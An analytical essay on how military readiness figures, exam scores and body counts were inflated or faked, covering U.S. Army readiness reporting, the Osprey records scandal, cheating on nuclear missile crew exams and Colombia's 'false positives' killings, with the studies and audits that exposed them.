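The U.S. Army's overall readiness rating, called a C-level, combines separate assessments of a unit's people, equipment and training. An older Army reporting regulation describes these assessments as both objective and subjective. Comparing the number of soldiers with the number the unit should have is fairly objective, but judging whether they are well trained is much less so, and the commander who makes that judgment is also responsible for training them.

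Even a count of equipment leaves some room for judgment. Under the U.S. Army's *Army Unit Status Reporting* (2010), the commander determines how many items are available, based on what the unit possesses or controls or on guidance from higher up. Suppose, with invented numbers, a unit needs 50 trucks and gets the top grade for having 90 percent of them. It has 41 in its motor pool and has lent five to a neighbouring unit. The commander has 92 percent if he counts the five as under his control, and 82 percent if he leaves them out. The same edition required units to download data from the Army's central systems while preparing their reports, which makes the official records harder to ignore but does not help when a record is wrong.

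The U.S. Army tells commanders to send reports that "neither mask nor exaggerate readiness deficiencies". A commander might exaggerate them because senior leaders also use the reports to manage resources. An older regulation states that the report "is not a unit report card" and that nobody should use it to compare commanders. That should give commanders less reason to distort it, but a general may still remember which of his units had poor ratings.

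The services track an aircraft's mission-capable rate, the percentage of time it can perform at least one of its missions, and its full mission-capable rate, the percentage of time it can perform all of them. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the F-35 fighter's mission-capable rate had fallen from 67 percent in fiscal 2021 to 44 percent in fiscal 2025. Its full rate had fallen from 38 to 25 percent, according to Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). Air Force officials blamed part of the latest drop on scarce parts, corrosion and late software that left new jets unable to perform their missions.

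Numbers this poor are good evidence that bad news can reach Congress, but the public does not always see it. GAO's *Tactical Aircraft* (2024) omitted mission-capable rates that the Defense Department considered sensitive. The department has an obvious reason to keep enemies from learning how many of its fighters work, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the rates against other evidence.

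A squadron could also raise its rate without repairing anything. The Pentagon counts only aircraft with operating squadrons, so moving unflyable ones to a maintenance depot would raise the figure, as the Congressional Budget Office notes in *Availability and Use of Aircraft in the Air Force and Navy*. If six of a squadron's 12 aircraft can fly, its rate is 50 percent. Sending four of the broken ones to a depot leaves six of eight able to fly, a rate of 75 percent. Aircraft also go to depots for major repairs, so the move would not look suspicious.

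### More required training than days to do it in

Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, two retired officers at the Army War College, began their 2015 study with Wong's 2002 finding that company commanders had to fit 297 days of required training into 256 available days. A company that did nothing else could have completed at most about 86 percent of it. In 2012 the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations where companies were going through the deployment cycle and found none where they could complete all their required training and administrative tasks.

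To find out what such companies told their superiors, Wong and Gerras held discussions with scores of officers for *Lying to Ourselves, Part One*. These included captains at two Army posts, majors at Fort Leavenworth, former battalion and brigade commanders, and staff officers in the Pentagon. The officers tended to begin with firm denials. After about 20 minutes they would start to use words such as "fudging" and "massaging", and then the admissions came more freely.

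One captain said that the smartest soldier in a squad of nine took a 15-minute online course nine times so that everybody had a certificate. Officers also routinely made up dates for counselling sessions that never took place, taking care to avoid weekends. Another captain reported for months that 90 percent of his vehicles were ready, although he knew they would all break down if anyone told him to move them. He thought it didn't matter because he was only "filling a box on a slide".

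Some deadlines made an accurate report impossible even for a unit that had done the work. One brigade commander had a weekly report due on Friday, so his battalions reported on Thursday and their companies on Wednesday. The companies therefore had to describe events that had not happened yet.

The officers who received these reports generally knew they were unreliable. One Pentagon staff officer, asked whether units sent in inaccurate data, replied, "Sure, I used to do it when I was down there." Another said nobody believed the data. Most of the former battalion commanders admitted many of the perfect scores in their briefings had probably been too optimistic. Wong and Gerras call this a "mutually agreed deception". It allowed the Army to show nearly 100 percent compliance and answer queries from Congress on time.

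When nearly every unit reports 100 percent, even experienced staff officers who know that many reports are false can't tell from the reports which units skipped one lecture and which skipped most of their training. They could correct the figures if every unit added 10 points, since they would only have to subtract 10.

False ratings had more serious consequences in Iraq and Afghanistan, where American units assessed the local forces that were supposed to take over the fighting. A new American unit would rate its partners low on arrival, raise the ratings during its tour and give the highest ones just before it left. The next unit would then rate the same forces low again. David Barno, a retired general, and Nora Bensahel argue in War on the Rocks' *Lying to Ourselves* that this distorted decisions about how long the wars should continue and how fast to withdraw. Comparing a departing unit's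 last rating with its successor's first would have revealed the pattern. A colonel told Wong and Gerras that "everyone wanted to believe what they wanted to believe", even though his unit reviewed these reports with the commanding general every 90 days.

Wong and Gerras relied on what officers told them in interviews and did not inspect any vehicles, so they could not estimate what share of reports were false. How To Lt Blog's *Review of Lying to Ourselves* also criticizes the study's reliance on self-report. Officers had little to gain by confessing to lies they hadn't told, although people in a group discussion may try to outdo each other's stories. The findings from 2002 and 2012 support the study's central claim, because any company that reported finishing training it could not finish must have sent a false report, but they do not establish how many companies did so.

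Other readers thought the study unfairly questioned officers' integrity, according to RallyPoint's *Army's paradox*. They have a point about its boldest claim, that officers lie "in the routine performance of their duties", which covers both a made-up counselling date and a false report on vehicles. Some participants said they reported carefully when a commander would use the information for a decision. Wong and Gerras answered that officers disagreed about which reports mattered. Some officers thought hiding an accidental weapon discharge was harmless, while others considered it a serious breach of discipline.

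### The Osprey's maintenance records

The Marine Corps' MV-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. One crashed in April 2000, killing 19 Marines, and another crashed that December, killing four. The Marines suspended flights and asked the Pentagon to delay its decision on full production. The Osprey was supposed to be fully mission-capable 75 percent of the time, but Time magazine reported that an outside review had found it fully prepared only 20 percent of the time. The Department of Defense's inspector general had warned in August that the department had not provided enough funding for logistical support to reach 75 percent.

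On 12 January 2001 the office of the secretary of the Navy received an anonymous letter and an audio tape concerning Lieutenant Colonel Fred Leberman, who commanded the Osprey training squadron at New River, North Carolina. The letter writer, who described himself as an Osprey mechanic, wrote that Leberman had ordered the squadron to report aircraft as fully capable when they could not fly. On the tape Leberman told his Marines that they had to lie because "this program is in jeopardy", according to CBS News' *More Bad News For The Osprey*.

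The Navy's aviation procurement command also received a package, and the television programme *60 Minutes* was preparing to report the story, so no single office could have quietly shelved the complaint. The Marines relieved Leberman of command six days after the letter arrived. The Concerned Sergeant, by contrast, had kept his letters away from the press, and the Army dropped his allegations after more than a year.

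At the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2001) the next day, Lieutenant General Fred McCorkle, the head of Marine aviation, compared an inflated readiness rate to a taxi owner claiming that 80 percent of his taxis are running when only 70 percent are. The claim makes the owner look better but doesn't make the taxis any less safe. McCorkle denied that anyone had pressured Leberman to improve his figures. His analogy left out the buyer, the Pentagon, which was about to decide whether to buy many more of the aircraft.

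The Pentagon's inspector general investigated for six months, conducted 700 interviews and examined more than 219,000 emails. According to CBS News, the investigation found that the squadron had falsified its records from 20 December to 11 January, and that Leberman had done it because he perceived pressure from above. It found no evidence that any senior officer had suggested it. A small number of officers at New River had known and done nothing.

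If the inspector general's dates are right, the squadron exaggerated its aircraft's readiness only after the Marines had grounded them, so the false records could not have contributed to either crash. But the mechanic claimed in the letter that the deception had gone on for more than two years. The investigators may have been unable to prove older falsification, or the mechanic may have been wrong. If the mechanic was right, there is reason to doubt what a Marine general told reporters in November, that the Osprey's readiness had recently risen from 57 to 73 percent.

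In September 2001 the Marines found three of eight accused officers derelict in their duties (Barisic, 2001, *Osprey investigation finds three liable*). Leberman and the colonel above him received letters of reprimand, the colonel because he should have known about the false reports. Penalizing superiors for failing to notice false reports gives them a reason to check, but there was little sign of checking in the next decade. The DoD Inspector General's *MV-22 Squadrons Could Improve Reporting of Mission Capability Rates and Readiness* (2013) found that five of six Osprey squadrons had calculated their rates from erroneous records.

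According to Breaking Defense's *Marines Brush Off DoD IG Criticisms Of V-22 Readiness Reporting* (2013), squadrons gave incomplete or inaccurate information in 199 of 265 readiness reports between fiscal 2009 and 2011. They also misrecorded an aircraft's status 167 out of 200 times when it was "out of reporting", a category that includes aircraft in depots. These mistakes can change which aircraft count towards the readiness rate. The inspector general blamed poor training and a failure to verify reports, and did not allege deceit. The Marines replied that their squadrons had completed more than 18 deployments on time with mission-capable aircraft, which is reassuring about the aircraft but does not make the reports accurate.

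### Eighty percent within a year

In September 2018, Defense Secretary James Mattis ordered the Air Force and Navy to make at least 80 percent of their F-16, F-18, F-22 and F-35 fighters mission-capable in the coming fiscal year. He also told them to cut the aircraft's operating costs every year, according to USNI News (2019). At the time, about half of the Navy's Super Hornets, its main version of the F-18, were mission-capable. One officer told the Washington Examiner that the problem had taken years to develop and would take years to fix (*Mattis memo ordering higher combat jet readiness sparks quiet freakout*).

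The Navy asked industry experts to review its maintenance and reformed its repair depots and supply chain. On 24 September 2019, days before the deadline, the Navy's *Naval Aviation Achieves SECDEF Readiness Target, Shifts Focus to Readiness Sustainment* (2019) announced that the Navy had passed the 80 percent target. But the announcement also said that the Navy was sustaining just over 320 mission-capable Super Hornets and had "surged" to 341 that month to reach its goal. If 341 was exactly 80 percent of the fleet, 320 was about 75 percent. Even 320 was a big improvement on the 250 to 260 aircraft of the previous decade.

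The Air Force missed its Mattis-era readiness goal for fighter jets. In a 2020 letter to the Senate, General Charles Brown gave the readiness rate for each type of fighter in its best month, but Defense News obtained the full-year rates for *The Air Force bails on Mattis-era fighter jet readiness goal* (2020).

| | Best month of fiscal 2019 | Whole year |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 75% (June) | 73% (F-16C), 70% (F-16D) |
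| F-22 | 68% (April) | 51% |
| F-35 | 74% (September) | 62% (F-35A) |

A fleet's best month can fairly represent its condition if its rate is rising. The F-35's rate climbed from 54.7 percent in October 2018 to 72.5 percent the following September, by the programme office's count in Fick (2019), so the September figure fairly described the fleet at that point. By contrast, the F-22 had its best month halfway through the year, and its average for the year was slightly lower than the year before. GAO later averaged the daily rates over the fiscal year and found that none of the fleets, including the Navy's, had reached 80 percent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO: Most Military Aircraft Fell Short on Readiness in Past Decade*.

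The Air Force could have raised its figures more easily by not flying. Its chief of staff, David Goldfein, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this was the fastest way to increase the rate, since mechanics could then work on the aircraft without interruption. But it would have undermined the goal, because pilots have to fly to stay ready. Another general later told Air Force Times that the Air Force had flown more instead.

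The Pentagon did not renew the target for fiscal 2020, and the Air Force went back to letting commanders set their own. Mattis had resigned in December 2018, and Air Force leaders had never liked the order. Goldfein had argued before the deadline that readiness also depended on trained crews and enough spare parts. He was right, but the Air Force was also about to miss the target. Squadrons could not have fixed the main problems by trying harder. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Most USAF Fighters Won't Meet 80 Percent Directive* reported that a hurricane had damaged some F-22s and a facility that maintained their stealth coating, and that the F-35s were short of parts.

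The Navy's success is harder to judge because the Navy keeps two records of whether a Super Hornet can fly. In the older system, maintenance staff record the hours each aircraft was available. In the newer one, commanders predict each day whether each aircraft will be ready to fly that day. CBO's *DECKPLATE and AMSRR* (2023), named after the two systems, compared them for 585 aircraft. The newer system's availability rate was 9 percentage points higher in 2017 and 22 points higher in 2021, while annual flying hours per aircraft fell. The Navy had begun using the newer system's rates in its reports to Congress.

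CBO did not find that this was gaming, though it looks like it. The older system had more obvious errors. In 59 percent of the months when it showed an aircraft as available the whole time, the aircraft never flew, compared with 2 percent in the newer system. The newer rates also correlated more closely with flying hours (0.68 against 0.60). CBO reasoned that artificial inflation would have weakened that correlation over time, but it had not weakened. Fewer aircraft also sat idle, which fits a real improvement.

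However, CBO's test could miss inflation spread evenly across the fleet, because the correlation would not have changed if commanders had raised every aircraft's rate by the same amount. CBO found no clear reason for the widening gap and suggested that commanders might have become more optimistic.

The F-35 programme office has since adopted the 80 percent target again, this time with a 2030 deadline and a plan to buy more spare parts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*.

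### Impossible demands and ambition

Officers in the Army's 1970 study blamed ambition for exaggerated readiness reports. Wong and Gerras put more weight on demands that nobody could meet, though they also found plenty of careerism. The two explanations call for different remedies. If ambition is the cause, the Army should stop promoting people who lie. But less ambitious company commanders would still have faced 41 more days of required training than they could fit into the year.

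Fear of standing out explains the invented counselling dates better than ambition does, because an officer can hardly get ahead by doing what nearly everyone else does. One officer told Wong and Gerras that a commander who truthfully reported 85 percent on a training course would look like a failure next to all the others who reported 100.

Impossible demands do not always produce false reports. The F-22 fleet had little chance of reaching 80 percent in a year, yet the Air Force's own data showed it at 51 percent. The whole service was missing the target for reasons everybody could see, so no squadron commander had to explain the failure alone. A captain with an unfinished training list would have had to explain his failure alone, and he could also expect that nobody would check his report.

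Leberman's motives were probably mixed. His squadron lacked the support it needed to reach 75 percent, and he told his Marines that he was protecting the programme. But he would presumably also have benefited if the programme had survived and his squadron had looked good.

Officers may also lie to help other units. A commenter on the republished version of Wong and Gerras's study, who said he had commanded a Navy squadron, recalled rating his squadron better than it deserved after it returned from a deployment. An honest rating would have drawn scarce spare parts away from squadrons about to leave. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the motive is believable wherever the same report is used to judge a unit and to decide what resources it gets.

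Wong and Gerras wanted a central authority to cut the number of requirements. For minor matters, they preferred sampling and audits to asking officers to vouch for everything. They also urged leaders to accept reports of 85 percent compliance in some areas. According to the 2002 figures, a company commander could have completed only about that much of the required training.

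## Cheating on US nuclear missile crew exams

Wong and Gerras wanted Army leaders to accept reports of less than 100 percent. The exams for officers who operate America's land-based nuclear missiles already had a passing score of 90 percent, but commanders came to treat 90 as a poor score. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to the exams, which served as a proxy for their competence.

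Malmstrom was one of three bases with 150 Minuteman III missiles each. Two officers at a time controlled ten missiles from an underground bunker for 24 hours. They followed checklists for everything, even for getting lunch, according to Northern Public Radio's *Ex-Missile Crew Members Say Cheating Is Part Of The Culture* (2014).

### When a pass was not enough

Crew members took three tests a month, each with about 30 questions, according to Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, the head of Air Force Global Strike Command, in the US Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). An officer needed 27 right answers to pass a 30-question test, so the only passing scores were 27, 28, 29 and 30. Such a test can catch people who don't know the material, but it gives a commander very little basis for ranking the rest.

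Commanders ranked officers by their exam scores anyway. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said commanders used the scores as a top factor in promotion, and sometimes as the only one, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016), a thesis that examines the official investigation report in detail, explains that they had little else to use. When a crew did its job well, nothing happened, so supervisors could tell officers apart only by their mistakes. High averages also helped commanders show that their units were ready for inspections, and a failed inspection often ended a commander's career. One lieutenant in Wyoming told Michigan Public (2014) that an officer who scored 90 was "a D student" and could expect to be treated like one.

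Even an officer who knew the material well had reason to worry. Suppose, for illustration, that he has a 97 percent chance of getting each question right. His chances are then roughly:

- 99 percent of passing a test
- 0.97³⁰ ≈ 40 percent of a perfect score on it
- 0.40³ ≈ 6 percent of perfect scores on all three tests in a month

He hardly needs help to pass, but he will almost never get perfect scores for a whole month without it. A colleague who cheats will have better scores, even if he knows less.

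The tests also got harder when people did well on them. An independent review for the Department of Defense (2014), led by retired general Larry Welch and retired admiral John Harvey, found this in both the Air Force and the Navy. Sailors told the reviewers that if too many of them passed, outside organisations would say the exams were not rigorous. Sharing answers would therefore have tended to make later tests harder for anyone who didn't receive them.

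### Answers by text message

Air Force investigators found the cheating by accident. According to the Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership*, they were looking into illegal drug use by two officers at a California base, and messages on those officers' phones led them to other officers, including some at Malmstrom. They found test material on the Malmstrom officers' phones. Fujii-Takamoto writes that the investigators notified the base's missile commander in August 2013, five months before the Air Force told the public.

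At first the Air Force said that one officer had sent answers to 16 others and that 17 more had admitted knowing about it, a total of 34. The number implicated rose to 92 later that month and to 100 by March, or about half of the roughly 190 launch officers at the base. But that figure includes people whom investigators later cleared. The official investigation reviewed 88 cases and substantiated 79 of them, about 42 percent of the launch officers. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* lists what the 79 had done:

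| | Officers |
|---|---|
| Received answers | 30 |
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for answers but did not get them | 3 |
| Knew and did not report it | 5 |

Sixty-seven officers, more than a third of those at the base, had received answers at least once. In January, officials had suspected only about 40 of the 92 implicated officers of cheating themselves, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *92 missileers implicated in cheating scandal*.

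The phone evidence covered the period from November 2011 to November 2013. Some officers had cheated once and others many times. Wilson said that four officers were at the centre of the network and the incident probably would never have happened without them.

NPR's interviews give good reason to doubt this. It reached eight former missile officers whose service spanned decades, and seven admitted to some kind of cheating. Edward Warren, who served at the Wyoming base from 2009 to 2013, said an instructor had told him about the cheating before he arrived. Senior officers there would look over a junior colleague's answers and suggest another look at number 5 or 11. That kind of help left no evidence, unlike the text messages at Malmstrom, which stayed on people's phones.

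Wilson said that investigators had found no evidence of cheating at the other two missile bases. But they had looked for it mainly by asking people, through focus groups and Wilson's request that every crew member disclose any knowledge of compromised tests. Anyone who admitted to such knowledge would have put their career at risk. When a reporter asked whether investigators had also done forensic analysis at the other bases, Wilson replied that they had gone where the evidence took them.

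### What the commanders knew

In the investigators' survey of missile officers, 60.2 percent agreed to some extent that their squadron's leaders knew of improper behaviour. One crew member said that cheating had gone on for years and "leadership pretends that cheating is not happening". Another called the squadron's leaders "just another generation of cheaters". The officers answered after the scandal broke, when it was convenient to blame their superiors. The investigators concluded that no commander had taken part in the cheating or known the specific methods, but that senior leaders had demanded very high scores while tacitly condoning those who helped junior officers get them.

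Outside experts also missed the cheating. According to Kristensen in *Defense Science Board*, a Pentagon task force under Welch warned in 2011 that nuclear inspections had in some cases become counterproductive. In April 2013, when the text messages had been circulating for 17 months, the same task force called the nuclear force "professional, disciplined, committed". Burns (2014) reported in *Cheating nuclear force described as 'thoroughly professional' in 2013* that the Air Force's chief of staff told other generals Welch's briefing gave him no reason to suspect a larger, hidden problem. The chief of staff's spokeswoman later said he had understood the report to be mainly about organisation, not personnel or attitudes.

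In March 2014, soon after the cheating became public, the Air Force removed nine of Malmstrom's leaders, nearly the whole operational chain of command, for failing to supervise their crews, and the wing commander resigned. It punished nobody above the base. Sixteen of the officers involved lost pay and received a reprimand, and most of the others received milder administrative penalties, according to Lowther's *A year later* (2015).

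### The sailor who reported it

In early February 2014 a sailor trying to qualify as an instructor at the Navy's reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina, told his superiors that someone had offered him answers to a written exam. The Navy suspended 30 senior enlisted instructors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy investigating a cheating scandal of its own* (2014).

Cheating in the Navy's nuclear reactor program had gone on for much longer than investigators could prove it had at Malmstrom. *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* (Bradley, 2014) reports that a file of old exams and answer keys probably left a controlled computer system between 2004 and 2006, and that sailors passed it around for at least seven years. The file stayed useful because the Navy hardly changed the exams. Of the 78 sailors implicated, the Navy cleared 32 and expelled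 34, and ten more faced a criminal investigation.

The sailor may have acted out of fear as well as conscience. He hesitated at first because he thought the cheating was so widespread. Then he saw news reports about Malmstrom, which Navy investigators called "a triggering event", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. They wrote that the reports made his fear of being caught outweigh the influence of his peers. The drug inquiry in California therefore helped to expose cheating in a different service on the other side of the country. Seven sailors who knew about the scheme said they kept quiet for fear of repercussions. The accused commonly said they had seen little risk of getting caught, according to PBS.

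The incentives also differed from those at Malmstrom. Sailors needed the Charleston qualification to become chief petty officers, and some had bought homes there hoping to get it. The Welch and Harvey review found that they wanted high scores too, but that qualifying mattered a great deal in itself. Hiding the exact scores would have left the motive to qualify in place. The Navy tightened security around the exams and said it would ease the pressure on instructors.

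### Were the missile officers competent?

James called it a "terrible irony" that the missile officers "didn't cheat to pass" but to get 100 percent. Wilson said that none of them had needed the answers to pass, and Lowther, who served on the investigation team, agrees. But their exam records alone cannot establish this, because an officer's score with the answers doesn't show what he would have scored without them. Warren told NPR that he had made sure junior officers didn't fail and had received similar help himself, so at his base, at least, some of the cheating was meant to help officers pass.

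A retest of the whole missile force, ordered by the head of US Strategic Command in January 2014, gives better evidence. Of the 472 officers who took it, 95.6 percent passed and 21 failed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*. The Pentagon said this was in line with historical averages. If many officers had depended on shared answers to pass, we would expect the pass rate to fall on a test taken under such scrutiny.

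The retest excluded the 34 officers the Air Force had identified first and already suspended. But the number implicated then rose to 92, so as many as 58 officers who came under suspicion later had probably taken the retest. Even if all 58 took it and accounted for all 21 failures, 37 of them passed. The pass rate does not show how many officers scored 100, though, and a drop in perfect scores would have been a better measure of how far cheating had inflated the results.

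Instructors also watched the crews work in a simulator of the launch bunker every month, which gave the Air Force a cross-check on the written exams. Warren and other former officers told NPR that nobody cheated in the simulator and that crews still did the work correctly. They had an interest in defending themselves and their colleagues, but the simulator was much closer to the real job than a written test.

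The evidence from inspections is more mixed. At Minot, the missile base in North Dakota, launch officers did poorly in a March 2013 inspection, and the Air Force suspended 19 of them in April. Malmstrom failed an inspection that August, but according to Wilson, the officer sent to help spent four months improving the security forces, which suggests that the problem was with the guards.

Even honest scores would have been a poor basis for promotion. Crews worked in pairs with their checklists open, while the exams tested individuals. The Welch and Harvey review found that the exams relied too much on rote memory and nuanced questions, and many crew members considered them irrelevant to how well they did the job. A pass was reasonable evidence that an officer knew the rules, but scoring 100 rather than 93 was weak evidence of being a better officer. Most of the cheaters were probably competent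 and wanted to protect their careers, although some may have needed the help.

### Pass or fail

In March 2014 Wilson announced that the exams would become pass-fail, much as the Army War College had suggested in 1970 for inspections. The pass mark stayed at 90 percent, but the Air Force stopped recording scores. This helps officers who can pass comfortably. The officer in the earlier example had a 60 percent chance of missing a perfect score on any one test and about a 1 percent chance of failing it.

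The Air Force also created a standard question bank covering up to 500 things crews must know, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changes Take Root in Missile Community*. Wilson took the idea from aircrews, who receive their question file in advance and so have much less to gain from stealing questions.

By February 2015 the Air Force had replaced the monthly tests with an extra simulator session, in which crews could make mistakes without being taken off duty. Wilson had complained that the older simulator sessions "have all evolved into evaluations", which left crews with little chance to practise without being judged. The new sessions could also turn into evaluations, since Michigan Public reported in July 2014 that promotions now depended more on performance in the simulator. Faking a launch drill in front of an instructor is harder than memorising a text message, but officers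 who know that every session counts towards promotion may still hide their weaknesses.

Evidence that the reforms lasted is limited. Lowther returned to the three bases after a year, interviewed more than 50 people and found dramatic change. The Air Force had carried out or begun 98 percent of the recommendations from its main improvement programme, but that figure doesn't separate finished changes from those just begun. Some experienced officers feared that a new commander or Air Force secretary would move the money and people elsewhere.

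GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) found that the Pentagon had made progress on the hundreds of recommendations from its 2014 and 2015 nuclear reviews. But it also found that the survey data the Pentagon was using to track the working environment in its nuclear forces were unreliable.

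## Colombia's "false positives"

In Colombia, soldiers gamed a body count by murdering civilians and reporting them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these killings "false positives". Most happened between 2002 and 2008, when the government was trying to defeat the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), the country's largest guerrilla group.

### How soldiers staged a kill

Jaime Castillo, a homeless beggar, disappeared from Bogotá in 2008. That October his sister identified his body at a mass grave more than 600 kilometres away, where forensic doctors told her he had been a guerrilla. The victims tended to be poor young men like him, and some had learning disabilities, according to the Pulitzer Center's *The ‘False Positives’ Scandal that Felled Colombia’s Military Hero* (2020). Soldiers paid "recruiters" to lure them to distant places with the promise of a job, then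 killed them.

The soldiers made the bodies look like those of guerrillas, sometimes carelessly. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) describes photographs of one victim with his boots on the wrong feet and another with a gun's magazine inside his boot. Forensic tests showed that the weapons beside some bodies had never been fired. A soldier who witnessed as many as 25 of these killings said that troops planted guns they had bought illegally or seized in earlier operations and not recorded.

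American officers had described the same trick to the Army War College in 1970. In Operation Speedy Express, the small number of captured weapons had cast doubt on the body count. Comparing weapons with bodies would have revealed much less in Colombia, because a unit with its own stock of guns could plant one on every body.

### Rewards for kills

Álvaro Uribe became president in August 2002 after promising to defeat the guerrillas. Soon afterwards, commanders began rewarding kills with money, leave, medals and promotions. One soldier said that a kill earned his unit 15 days of leave, and that soldiers tried to "earn" it before important holidays. A sergeant involved in the killings won a trip to the United States for a course on human rights, and took part in more killings after he returned.

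A secret directive of November 2005 put some of the rewards in writing, including payments for killing or capturing members of illegal armed groups, seizing weapons and providing information. The payments were meant for outside informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some collected them. No superior had to authorise an operation in advance, and a unit could justify a killing with intelligence it produced afterwards. The directive allowed at most 15 rewards for top guerrilla leaders but set no limit for ordinary fighters, whose deaths were the easiest to fake. Nobody would miss an unknown fighter, whereas a famous commander who had been reported dead might turn up alive.

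In May 2006 a presidential decree added bonuses of up to 12 months' salary for operations of "national importance". The decree applied only to very senior people, and Uribe revoked it a year later. Acemoglu and colleagues do not think it caused false positives directly, but it was part of the same policy.

Officers also competed in rankings. General Mario Montoya, who commanded the army from February 2006 to November 2008, ranked its units every week. In July 2006 the top division had reported 379 kills, 285 captures and 32 surrenders, a total of 696. The bottom division had only 67 kills but more than twice as many captures and surrenders, so its total was above

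67 + 2 × (285 + 32) = 701.

If both divisions had reported honestly, the worst-ranked had therefore removed slightly more guerrillas from the war than the best. It had also taken more prisoners, who could be questioned. That year, Montoya signed a policy document stating that "kills are not the most important thing, they are the only thing".

Much of Brigade XI's body count may have been false. A colonel in the brigade confessed to 57 false positives. He said that officers who missed their quota of kills had to leave and that his commander wanted the brigade to top the list. When a general took over the brigade, he investigated its unusually high number of kills and fired the colonel. Reported kills fell from 181 a year to 60. Less fighting may explain some of that drop, but probably not most of it.

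### Counting the victims

The United Nations human rights office estimated that the army may have killed as many as 5,000 civilians. The Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP in Spanish), a tribunal created under the 2016 peace deal with the FARC, published a provisional figure of 6,402 in 2021. It raised this to 7,837 in April 2026 and 7,961 in November, according to El Espectador's *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos* (2026).

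The 2021 total covers 2002 to 2008, and the two later ones cover 1990 to 2016. Uribe objected that the new count included 18 years when he did not govern (Panza, 2026, *Expresidente Uribe reaccionó a 7.837 falsos positivos y arremetió contra Iván Cepeda*). He was right, but he was president for all but the first seven months of the period covered by the 2021 total of 6,402.

The tribunal has established the time, place and circumstances of fewer deaths. Radio Santa Fe's *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026) reports 2,702 such deaths from 2002 to 2008, with a peak of 856 in 2007. The tribunal has identified the 7,961 victims by name from databases, reports and testimony, which takes less evidence than reconstructing each killing.

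The best evidence on the share of false kills comes from the Caribbean coast. JEP (2025) examined a representative sample of 796 deaths that 19 military units there had reported as operational results between 2002 and 2008, and found that 604 of them, almost 76 percent, were unlawful. Historians still argue about whether the total number of dead reported in Vietnam was too high, but the count from these Colombian units would have been mostly worthless as a measure of progress against the guerrillas even if they could produce a body for nearly every report.

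### Colonels and weak courts

Acemoglu and colleagues wanted to know why some places had more false positives than others. They extended Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured work to an officer who can either fight guerrillas or murder civilians, and whose superiors reward the reported total. In the simplest case, fighting kills no civilians by accident and neither activity makes the other harder. The officer's effort at murdering civilians is then

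π × *s* × α ÷ *c*.

Here *s* is the strength of the reward, π is how much the officer cares about it, α is how easily he can pass off a dead civilian as a guerrilla, and *c* reflects how bad such killings are for him. Weak local courts raise α because nobody investigates properly. The terms multiply, so no reward would lead to murders if α were zero, and a bigger reward does the most damage where officers are ambitious and courts are weak.

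The model also helps distinguish murder from accident. If the dead civilians were all accidental victims of heavier fighting, officers who could report accidents as kills would have had more reason to fight, so areas with weak courts should also have seen a bigger rise in real guerrilla deaths. If soldiers were murdering civilians on purpose, there is no reason to expect this difference.

To test this, the study followed 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010. Its data on killings came from a Jesuit research centre that used press reports and information from local clergy. The centre's conservative count was 1,513 victims from 1988 to 2011. The study measured the weakness of local courts by the share of complaints against public officials between 1995 and 1999 that concerned judicial officials. Because this is a share rather than a count, a place where people rarely complain about anyone does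 not automatically appear to have good courts.

For ambition, the study used the share of brigades in each municipality that colonels commanded. The army had grown so fast that it ran short of generals and gave colonels brigades that only generals used to lead. Promotion to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career, so a colonel had more to gain from a high count. The averages per municipality per year were as follows:

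| | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive incidents | 0.010 | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| Civilians killed in them | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
| Guerrillas and paramilitaries killed | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |
| Share of brigades led by colonels | 10.6% | 22.4% | 44.3% |

While the rewards were in force, false-positive deaths rose more than ninefold and real combat deaths fell by about a third. But many other things changed in those years, including the guerrillas' retreat to more remote areas, which would have reduced real combat deaths anyway. The study therefore compared changes between municipalities, allowing for permanent differences between them and for anything that affected the whole country in a given year. It also controlled for characteristics such as population, poverty and earlier attacks.

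False positives rose more where colonels led more of the brigades. The estimate is 0.032, with a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of 0.016. Because the outcome is the logarithm of one plus the number of incidents, a municipality that would have had none under generals would have had about 0.03 a year under colonels. The average was 0.13. The estimate for weak courts is 0.159, with a standard error of 0.039. It is for an unrealistic change, from none of the complaints being about judicial officials to all of them, so its larger size does not mean that courts mattered five times as much.

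To compare the two estimates, Acemoglu and colleagues calculated what would have happened under better conditions. They estimated that if generals had led every brigade, there would have been 52 fewer incidents out of 750 and 72 fewer deaths out of 1,181, a drop of 6 or 7 percent. If every municipality had had courts as good as the best, there would have been 76 fewer incidents and 112 fewer deaths, a drop of about 10 percent. Real combat deaths would have fallen by about 2 percent with generals in command and risen slightly with better courts. Real combat deaths did not rise more where courts were weak, which counts against the idea that the false positives were accidents.

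Together, these changes would have prevented only about a sixth of the recorded false positives. Most of the increase was shared by the whole country, so the comparison cannot explain it. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the rewards may have mattered much more than who commanded the brigades or how good the courts were.

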